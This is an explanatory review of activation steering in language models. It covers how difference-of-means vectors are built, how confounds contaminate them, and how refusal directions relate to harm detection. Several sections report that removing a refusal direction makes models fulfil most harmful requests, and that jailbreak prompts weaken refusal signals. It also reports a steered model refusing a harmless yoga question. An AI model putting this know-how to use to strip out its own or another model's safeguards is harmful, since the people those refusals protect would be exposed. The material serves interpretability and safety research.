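# Side effects of activation steering on reasoning and output diversity in language models

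## How activation steering works and what counts as a side effect

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it is running. The model computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, and steering adds another list, the steering vector, to them at a chosen point. The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Researchers have used the method to make models more or less agreeable, honest, cheerful or likely to refuse requests. Steering usually changes other behaviours too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier work that steering a model towards brevity can make it seem less expert, and that steering it towards a harmless style of answer can weaken its refusals.

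### From tokens to text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Every list in a given model has the same length. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model used in some of the first steering experiments, has 1,600 numbers per list, and large models have up to tens of thousands.

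The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block reads the current list for a token, computes something from it, and adds the result back in (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it this way earlier, and points out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Steering relies on this, since numbers that a researcher adds at layer 13 travel on to layer 14 and beyond just as the model's own do.

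After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by a large table to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If only three tokens existed, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. A change in the activations therefore affects the choice of the next token and, through that token, everything the model writes afterwards.

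### Finding a vector and adding it

The standard method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested on Meta's Llama 2 chat models in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It starts from contrastive examples, which are two sets of texts, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not. They used multiple-choice questions with two answers. One question was whether the model consented to a change that would make it speak in more slang; answer A meant yes and answer B meant no. The model processes each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, so the two texts in a pair differ by a single token.

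The researchers then record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter. They average the activations over the texts that show the behaviour, average them again over the texts that do not, and subtract:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

This is the difference of means. The hope is that whatever the two sets have in common cancels out and only the behaviour remains, although a vector can also pick up features that merely happen to go along with the behaviour. While the model writes its answer, the researchers add the vector to the residual stream at the chosen layer, for every token after the user's prompt:

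h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation before steering, h' the activation after it, and α the steering strength. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour.

Suppose a toy model has three numbers per activation, and the positive examples average (3, 1, 1) while the negative ones average (1, 2, 1). The difference is v = (2, −1, 0). Adding v to a token's activation of (1, 2, 4) gives (3, 1, 4) at strength 1 and (5, 0, 4) at strength 2. Suppose also that the first number is the model's score for "Yes", the second is its score for "No", and there are no other tokens to choose from. The probability of "Yes" is then 27% without steering, 88% at strength 1 and more than 99% at strength 2. The third number doesn't change because it is the same in both averages. In a real model with thousands of numbers per activation, v will almost never be zero for every number that affects other behaviours.

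Steering also requires choosing a layer and a strength. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the model with 7 billion parameters, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the one with 13 billion. They kept the strength low because both human readers and GPT-4 judged the text to be worse at larger values. Low strengths still had a sizeable effect on corrigibility, the tendency to accept correction by humans. In the larger model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength −1. Steering had less effect on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The average probability of the sycophantic answer fell slightly in both directions, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 when steering towards sycophancy and 0.56 when steering away from it.

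Strengths from different papers are not comparable, because a strength of 2 can change the activations slightly in one experiment and a lot in another. Panickssery and colleagues rescale the vectors for different behaviours to a common size before multiplying them by the strength. Ong and colleagues scale each vector to length one, multiply it by a further factor that evens out the push across layers, and add the result to the prompt tokens as well as the answer tokens.

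### Adding a direction or removing it

Some experiments take a direction out of the activations instead of adding one. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, list this operation, projection, beside addition. It measures how much of v the activation already contains and subtracts that amount:

h' = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

The term h·v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖v‖² is the same sum for v with itself, which is 5 in the toy model. For the activation (3, 1, 4), h·v is also 5, so projection subtracts v once and leaves (1, 2, 4). For (1, 2, 4), h·v is 0, so projection changes nothing. Adding v at strength −1 would also turn (3, 1, 4) into (1, 2, 4), but it would turn (1, 2, 4) into (−1, 3, 4), where h·v has gone past 0 to −5.

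The change made by projection therefore depends on the input, while addition shifts every token's activations by the same amount. Zou and colleagues consider this uniformity a drawback of fixed vectors. Projection cannot strengthen a behaviour, because it only removes a direction. Researchers have used both operations on the refusal direction, the steering vector found by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it makes a model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less.

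Steering vectors can also come from methods other than difference of means. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to tell the two sets of activations apart, and its weights can serve as the vector. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. A user can pick the direction, or feature, whose apparent meaning fits the purpose. A trained vector is found by optimisation, which adjusts v step by step until the steered model's output matches a set of sample responses.

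Researchers still disagree somewhat about how good each source is. Sparse autoencoder features did badly on AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attribute much of this to how the features were chosen. With a better selection procedure, the features came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra weights.

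### Where the method came from and why people use it

In 2016, researchers were already adding smiles to faces by moving an image generator's internal state along a meaningful direction. Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for language models in 2022, but each new vector required its own optimisation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues avoided this optimisation in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference to part of a new prompt's activations. A wedding vector made the same way raised the share of GPT-2-XL's texts that mentioned weddings from about 2% without steering to more than 90% at the best layer.

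Zou and colleagues followed within months with a much wider programme covering honesty, power-seeking, emotion and bias. They mostly used the main axis of variation among the paired differences instead of their average. CAA came at the end of the same year, though later papers often cite it as Rimsky et al. 2024. It replaced Turner's single pair of prompts with hundreds to average out the noise.

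Part of steering's appeal is practical. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and prompting changes its input, while steering changes its activations. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Weights to Activations* that a user can switch steering off at once. It also usually needs less data than fine-tuning and adds little computation at run time. For Llama 2 7B, Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector and ten minutes on two to fine-tune, a modest saving. Steering can also be combined with prompting. A system prompt asking for corrigible behaviour raised the 13-billion-parameter model's corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93.

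Studies disagree on whether steering works better than a good prompt. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 130 papers and concluded that representation engineering methods, which include steering, tend to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning, with little loss of the model's abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. No steering method produced a stronger effect than a written prompt without also producing larger side effects.

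Plain difference of means did poorly. The table gives results on the smaller model, with each method at its best overall setting. All three scores are on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in the target concept | Loss of relevance to the instruction | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The comparison by Yang and colleagues deserves more weight than the survey because it tested every method on the same models and tasks, though it covered only two fairly small models. Steering's main remaining advantage is that users can adjust its strength numerically, which a prompt doesn't allow. Some trained steering methods also produce a stronger effect than the prompt did, but with drawbacks.

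### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is any change that steering causes other than the one its user intended. Ong and colleagues use a similar definition. They steer one behaviour, score all the others, and count every shift, up or down. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, count only cases where a procedure meant to improve behaviour A makes behaviour B worse. This narrower definition suits engineers who want to protect a particular behaviour, but it leaves out accidental improvements and changes that are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as a model starting to explain more. Yang and colleagues found that some weak steering raised scores on tests unrelated to the target, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain.

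Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on what the steering was meant to do. Fewer refusals are the goal when a researcher removes the refusal direction, but a side effect when someone steers for a friendlier tone.

To measure a side effect, researchers run the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts and compare the scores. They can also steer in a random direction to check how much damage any disturbance would do. When Ong and colleagues did this at strengths that left the text intact, random vectors moved the scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median of the statistically significant side effects was 0.20 to 0.25. At those strengths, the direction of steering therefore matters far more than the disturbance itself.

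Side effects fall into four broad kinds:

- **Changed safety behaviour.** The model complies with harmful requests it used to refuse, or refuses harmless ones. Yu and colleagues test for the first of these by steering models towards corrigibility and counting how many harmful requests they then fulfil.
- **Less varied text.** Variety can shrink within a single output, which repeats its words (sample-level diversity), or across many outputs, which come to resemble one another (set-level diversity). At high strengths the text can break down altogether into loops or fragments.
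- **Lower accuracy.** The model gets more questions wrong on tests of knowledge, mathematics or reasoning.
- **Shifts in unrelated traits.** Tone, thoroughness, apparent expertise or social bias changes although nobody steered for it.

Researchers have not studied the four equally. Yang and colleagues use fifteen measures, which cover fluency, knowledge, mathematics, jailbreaks, refusals and social bias, but not variety across outputs. A model that gave a thousand users the same fluent, relevant answer would not be marked down for the repetition.

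The different kinds of side effects can also overlap. A steered model will fail a mathematics test if it breaks off into fragments halfway through a calculation or if it refuses to answer. Neither failure shows that the model has become worse at mathematics, and telling these cases apart requires reading the output as well as the score.

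## What a contrast between examples captures and what it leaves out

A difference of means rarely isolates the target behaviour, because it includes every average difference between the two sets of examples and cancels out whatever they share. Some side effects of steering therefore come from the choice of examples.

### The algebra of subtraction

Suppose that an activation h is a sum of features. Each feature has its own direction f, and an amount a that measures how strongly it is present:

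h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. There is good evidence for it for many concepts, though probably not for all. Averaging the activations over each set of examples and subtracting gives

v = (ā₁⁺ − ā₁⁻)f₁ + (ā₂⁺ − ā₂⁻)f₂ + … + (āₙ⁺ − āₙ⁻)fₙ

where ā⁺ is a feature's average amount in the positive examples and ā⁻ its average in the negative ones. If the two averages are equal, the bracket is zero and the feature drops out. Otherwise it stays in, in proportion to the gap. Nothing in the formula depends on which feature the researcher was after.

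A researcher might use multiple-choice questions to build a vector for agreeing with the user. The agreeing answer is usually A, and the positive set happens to contain more questions about politics. The positive and negative sets contain the same number of harmful requests, which the model recognises as harmful.

| Feature | Average in positive set | Average in negative set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
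| Target behaviour (agreeing) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Answer letter A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Topic (politics) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Harm detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The vector is (1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0), so adding it pushes the model towards agreement, the letter A and politics together. Doubling the strength makes the push (2.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0), which leaves the proportions unchanged, as does any other increase in strength. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the four features are at right angles to one another and their directions have equal length, the vector's cosine similarity with the target behaviour is 0.81.

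Harm detection is missing from the vector because it was strongly active in both sets of examples and did not vary between them. A model can therefore have and use a feature that the vector omits. This matters for safety because models can detect harm separately from deciding to refuse.

In real models, the directions are seldom at exact right angles. Models seem to store more features than they have numbers per activation (superposition), so some directions must overlap. If politics and harm detection had a cosine similarity of 0.2, the topic part of the vector would also move the activation by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 along the harm-detection direction. So a vector can slightly disturb a feature that the two sets had in common.

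Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, observed the cancellation directly. They made a corrigibility vector for the smallest Gemma 2 model and compared it with the model's ordinary activations, which have default components that are present whatever the text is about. Random texts, positive examples and negative examples all had strongly negative values along one of these components, and the subtraction had removed it from the steering vector.

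They also found that 51.2% of the sparse autoencoder features active on either kind of example were stronger on the negative examples, so the vector pushes down about as many features as it pushes up. A sparse autoencoder can't represent negative amounts, and it corrects for default components that the vector no longer has, so its breakdown of a steering vector into features can be badly wrong. When Mayne and colleagues gave the autoencoder a list of zeros, four of the five strongest features were the same as for the corrigibility vector. They suggest running the autoencoder on the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting afterwards.

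### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how reliable these vectors are. It tested CAA on 40 datasets, most of them about personality traits and AI risk, with Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. Tan and colleagues steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and, at each strength, subtracted the score of the other answer from the score of the answer that shows the behaviour. They then fitted a straight line to the seven results and called its slope the steerability. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it was meant to strengthen.

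Earlier papers had mostly reported averages over many questions. Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions and found some with negative slopes for every behaviour they tested. In several datasets, almost half of the questions moved the wrong way. This is easy to miss in an average. If 60 questions out of 100 move by +1 and the other 40 by −0.5, the average is still +0.4.

The researchers randomised the answer letters, so that A and B each stood for the desired answer half the time. In the table above, that would reduce the letter's difference to 0. Steering still worked better when the desired answer had one letter rather than the other, and the better letter varied by dataset. It was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for one on self-awareness. In datasets with "Yes" and "No" answers, models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes". For some datasets, these biases accounted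 for a large part of the variation between questions.

Balancing had removed the letter from the average difference, but the vector's effect still depended on the letter. The algebra doesn't rule this out, because it describes only what goes into the vector, not how later layers respond when the vector is added. Those layers may respond differently when the desired answer is B.

Steerability was similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets, so it seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. The vectors also generalised fairly well to prompts with an added instruction, but less well where the instruction had changed the model's usual behaviour a lot. This is a problem because people often steer to get behaviour that a model doesn't normally show. These results come from two models, both now old, choosing between two fixed answers.

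### Warning signs in the activations

Later work looked for properties of the training examples that predict an unreliable steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested 36 similar datasets on Llama 2 7B. On about a third of the test questions, steering shifted the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

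The steering vector is the average of the differences between paired examples, and one predictor of a dataset's steerability was how closely those differences agreed in direction. If they point in many directions, they largely cancel and leave a short vector that resembles none of them. The difference for a single pair was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones.

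Separability was the other. Braun placed all the activations on the line through the two averages and calculated the discriminability index:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

d′ is the gap between the averages of the positive and negative examples, divided by the typical spread around them. If the averages are −1 and +1 and each set has a standard deviation of 0.65, d′ is about 3.1 and the sets barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and many positive examples lie among the negative ones. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

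Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found much the same in six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two sets. The correlation was 0.76, and 0.74 when they controlled for the dataset or for the layer. To find out why, they built artificial activations from a known target direction and a random mixture of other features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means recovered the known direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models for a related measure, how accessible a concept is to a linear readout.

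Such measures take little compute, because they need only the activations used to build the vector. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used d′ to choose the layer for five behaviours in three recent models. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the best improvement available at any layer. Trying the top three layers gave 97%, with 15 test runs instead of 110. When the models wrote free text, the top three layers gave 90% to 100%.

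Hundia and colleagues found it harder to predict which individual inputs would respond to steering. Prediction worked on multiple-choice questions when d′ was high but gave inconsistent results in free text. A user can rank layers and datasets this way but can't tell which answer will go wrong.

The formulas for these measures also count any consistent difference between the two sets as signal, even an unwanted one. In the worked example, the letter and the topic raise the squared length of the vector from 1.00 to 1.52. If the spread within each set stays the same, the signal-to-noise ratio rises by 52% even though the vector is worse. The artificial activations could not reveal this problem because their unwanted features were random noise that did not consistently favour either set. So although a low score is a good reason to distrust a vector, a high score can come from a consistent confound.

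### Planting a confound on purpose

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm a confound can do by deliberately introducing one. They took ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark, sorted the instructions into five groups by topic, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group.

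Their vectors used a variant of the difference of means called grand-mean centring, which subtracts the average over all the concepts rather than the average of one negative set. The benchmark rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. It then takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low whenever any one of them is low.

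The vectors scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed examples, a loss of 46%. With the skewed examples, the cosine similarity between the vector and the planted topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of the vector's squared length lay along the topic.

Xenos and colleagues then tried two ways to repair the vector. The first used the topic labels to estimate the topic direction and subtract it from the vector, which brought the score to 0.583. The second, their own method, needs no topic labels. It finds directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts do, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies in those directions. Since topics also vary within the other concepts, the method treats topic as irrelevant to the target concept. This cut the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction to 0.071 and raised the score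 to 0.543, closing about 86% of the gap between the damaged vector's score and that of the label-based repair.

The experiment used an extreme skew of 90% and only ten concepts, so it shows that topic can ruin a vector, but not that it usually does. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training sets have a milder form of the problem. On the regular benchmark, which had no planted skew, the same projection raised the scores of plain difference-of-means vectors by 0.28 to 0.36 in three models, though part of that gain may come from removing random noise. A written prompt still scored higher than any of the vectors.

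The projection uses the other concepts to identify nuisance features, so it would mistake a confound that varies only in the target concept's own examples for part of the concept and leave it in. It also cannot restore a feature that cancelled out in the subtraction.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A contaminated vector may still strengthen the behaviour it was made for, so a successful test says little about what the vector contains. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a formal result. For small pushes, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

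Δo ≈ αJv

where α is the steering strength and J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes. Suppose there is a direction v₀ that has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and the vectors v and v + v₀ produce the same output. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so there are infinitely many such vectors.

In the toy model with three numbers per activation, only the first two numbers affect the scores for "Yes" and "No". The vectors (2, −1, 0) and (2, −1, 5) therefore change the model's answers in exactly the same way, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.41. A researcher could not determine which vector was the "right" one by testing the answers.

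Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for the same thing in Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model. They made vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and added random directions at right angles to them. Classifiers scored the texts for the trait. On average, the scores changed by 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional limit of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors along the main axis of variation in the activations. The cosine similarities between the two kinds ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

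The experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. The classifiers measured only the trait, and two vectors that both have little effect could also get similar classifier scores. In a further test, the researchers added a vector perpendicular to the steering vector and equally long. By their figures, it shifted the next-token scores 54% to 105% as far as steering did. The outputs therefore differed in some respects, and two vectors that do equally well on the target trait could still have different side effects.

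In Braun's results, seven ways of writing the training prompts for the same behaviour gave steering vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. The vectors still had similar average effects and did well and badly on largely the same datasets, but they agreed much less on individual questions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath found that the vectors still shifted the traits as intended, and they describe the limitation as "representational, not functional". Their proof holds only where the linear approximation does. It undermines the inference from "this vector makes the model more truthful" to "this direction is how the model represents truth".

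### Splitting a vector into its concepts

If a difference of means is a mixture, it should be possible to separate its parts. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues did this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) with a small sparse autoencoder. They matched each positive activation with the most similar negative one and subtracted, which gave thousands of differences instead of a single average. They trained the autoencoder to reconstruct each difference using about four of 16 directions. Finally, they steered with each direction, had a language model describe what had changed in the text, and kept the directions that were relevant and distinct.

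One of their vectors came from contrasting medical questions and answers with general instructions. In one layer of a Qwen model, it split into four parts: cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatment, research findings, and disease. Steering with the whole vector made the model write about one or another of these topics depending on the prompt, and also about odd ones such as the fuel consumption of heavy traffic.

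To measure this, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main concept that steering had added to each of 128 answers, and calculated how similar the names were. In seven of eight settings, the separate directions were more consistent than the whole vector, with average similarities of 0.29 to 0.55 against 0.14 to 0.24. In the eighth, the whole vector scored 0.50 and the separate directions 0.44, because that vector was already almost entirely about one concept, cyberattacks. Some of the advantage comes from the selection step, since choosing among random individual differences in the same way also improved consistency, though usually by less.

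The parts of a steering vector can counteract one another. A vector made from unsafe and safe answers contained directions for several kinds of harmful content, but also directions for refusing a request or calling it illegal. Steering with the whole vector had little of the effect its label suggests. Removing a refusal direction strengthened that effect, mainly in the earlier of the two layers tested. A weak result can therefore occur because parts of the vector partly cancel each other, not only because the model represents the behaviour poorly.

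### What better-matched pairs can repair

The obvious remedy is to write pairs of texts that differ only in the target behaviour. In the worked example, balancing the letters and topics turns (1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0) into (1.0, 0, 0, 0), leaving only that behaviour.

Balancing the examples works for properties that a researcher can name and control. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where a direction for age also changes gender if most of the old people in the examples are men. Balanced pairs reduce the problem. In logic tasks, a vector made from correct and incorrect answers can encode a preference for one answer label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists balancing the labels among the remedies.

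Properties that nobody thought of are harder to balance. Xenos and colleagues point out that imbalances can remain even in a deliberately balanced dataset. Some properties are also so closely tied to a behaviour that a writer can hardly hold them constant. For example, a thorough answer is usually longer than a careless one, and forcing both to the same length changes what it means to be thorough.

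Matching the examples more closely doesn't recover features that both sets share, and it can remove those features more completely. If both texts in every pair contain the same harmful request, whatever the model computes about that request alone cancels exactly. Capturing harm detection requires contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, but that contrast also captures other differences, such as those in topic and in the model's readiness to refuse.

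Better examples also seem unable to make steering reliable for a behaviour that has no single direction. Braun compared seven prompt types, including some that used explicit instructions or worked examples to bring out the behaviour more clearly. Depending on the type, steering still shifted the model the wrong way on 29% to 43% of test questions, and no type was clearly the best. Braun concludes that the main problem is how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but the comparison covered one model, and all the test questions used the format of one of the seven types, which may have favoured that type.

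Even a direction that stands for one concept can have wide effects when added to the residual stream. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested several kinds of sparse autoencoder, whose features are supposed to separate concepts. Steering with a feature raised its own concept but also measurably changed many unrelated ones. Correlations between features and concepts gave little indication of these effects, which the researchers found only when they steered with the features and measured several concepts at once.

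## Parts of a model's safety behaviour that a refusal vector misses

The refusal direction is probably the best-studied steering vector. It can control refusal very well and still leave out much of what a model computes when it handles a dangerous request.

### One direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. This gave candidate vectors, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate instructions while changing little else.

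They then tested the chosen vector on 100 new harmful instructions and 100 harmless ones. They counted replies with typical refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a classifier to check for harmful content. Without steering, the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and usually answered the harmless ones. Removing the vector's direction made refusals much rarer and the replies less safe. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

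"Mediates" here means that removing the direction largely eliminates refusal and adding it produces refusal. The experiment doesn't show how the model recognises harm. It also can't separate a direction for harm from a direction for refusal, because the models refused almost all the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones.

In some models, removing the refusal direction only partly stopped refusals. On a second benchmark, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed fulfilled 22.6% of harmful requests when it had its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and 79.9% when it did not. Qwen 7B fulfilled 79.2% with its system prompt and 74.8% without it. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the content of the prompts fully explains the difference between the two model families.

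### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat formats add a few marker tokens after the request.

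Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model refused. A harmful request that the model answered was therefore close to other harmful requests at the end of the request, but close to other answered requests at the end of the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They described a request, such as making a cake, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether it could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction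 left it at "No".

The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction. "No" is the correct answer when the request is for a cake, but it is also a typical refusal word. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post about the work, a reader objected that a model answering "No" has not declined to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may mainly produce refusal words. When the request was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction also gave "No", although the correct answer was "Certainly". Both results would make sense if the direction simply makes the model more likely to say "No". The test therefore shows that the refusal direction doesn't make a cake seem harmful, but the direction may still affect the model's judgement of harm.

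With some jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time in Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, was right 17.8% of the time.

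*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that features for particular kinds of harm come earlier in the computation and feed into features that trigger refusal more directly. Suppressing the later features blocks refusal even though the earlier ones have detected the harm. A vector that acts mainly on the later stage can therefore switch off refusal in a model that still detects the harm. Building the vector by contrasting harmful requests the model refused with harmful requests it answered would separate the two stages more sharply, since any harm signal common to both sets would cancel.

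### How far apart the two directions are

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) shows how much the similarity between a model's harm and refusal directions depends on where they are measured. The study examined four open models. In one of them, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the harm direction at the end of the request had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later token, which makes them nearly perpendicular (about 81 degrees apart).

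When the refusal and harm directions were both taken from the end of the request, their cosine similarity was 0.977, but this figure means little because the two contrasts used overlapping sets of prompts. A refusal direction taken from within the model's written reasoning had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction.

The low cosine of 0.16 shows that the two directions differ, but not that harm detection and refusal are independent. Attention moves information from one token to another and changes its form on the way, so refusal could depend heavily on harm detected at an earlier token and still have its own direction at the later one.

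Other recent measurements of the similarity between harm and refusal directions vary just as widely. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines that are 0.76 to 0.97 of the ceiling for the comparison, close enough that the study uses harm as a proxy for refusal. In *HARC* (2026), the similarity in Llama-3.1-8B peaks around layer 12 and drops in the late layers. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found only weak alignment between harm and refusal-related directions over long conversations.

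Reblitz-Richardson also tested what refusal depends on, mainly in OLMo-3-7B, a model from the research institute Ai2, by copying activations between matched requests and measuring the effect on refusal and on moral judgement. Copying only the part of the activations that lay along 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and on much that lies outside the moral directions, but little on the model's wider moral knowledge. The refusal result comes from 42 pairs of requests, too few for a precise estimate of the gap between refusal and judgement.

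In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. Removing OLMo's refusal direction barely changed its accuracy. A refusal vector thus seems to bypass moral judgement in OLMo but disturb it in Llama.

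### How many dimensions refusal needs

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. Control means that adding the directions causes refusal and removing them stops it. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if control improves as one uses more directions, up to t, and hardly improves after that.

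They took 200 contrastive pairs, subtracted the activations within each pair, and extracted one, two, three or five directions from the 200 differences. They compared three ways of doing this:

- **K-means** sorts the differences into groups and uses the average of each group. With a single group, the result is the ordinary difference of means.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** first subtracts the overall average and then finds the axes along which the differences vary most.
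- **Singular value decomposition (SVD)** finds the main axes without subtracting the average.

With k directions, steering adds a weighted sum of them:

h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Removal takes out whatever part of the activation lies in the space that the k directions span.

The study covered two kinds of refusal. Safety refusal comes from safety training, and its pairs contrasted harmful with harmless requests. General refusal occurs when, for example, an instruction tells the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fusion. Here, each pair combined a harmless question and a refusing reply with the same question and a helpful reply. Steering counted as successful only if the reply changed as intended and stayed coherent.

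For safety refusal, one direction was enough in both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and adding more helped little. However, more than one direction worked. K-means, SVD and PCA all found effective directions in Qwen, and K-means and SVD did in Llama. PCA may have done worse in Llama because it subtracts the average that ordinary steering relies on. Wang and colleagues note that finding several effective directions is consistent with a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, which found multiple independent refusal directions and cones of them.

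In Llama, removing even five directions for general refusal had little effect in any of four test settings. In Qwen, removing five changed refusals but also made many replies incoherent. Removing the directions for safety refusal did little to suppress general refusal either.

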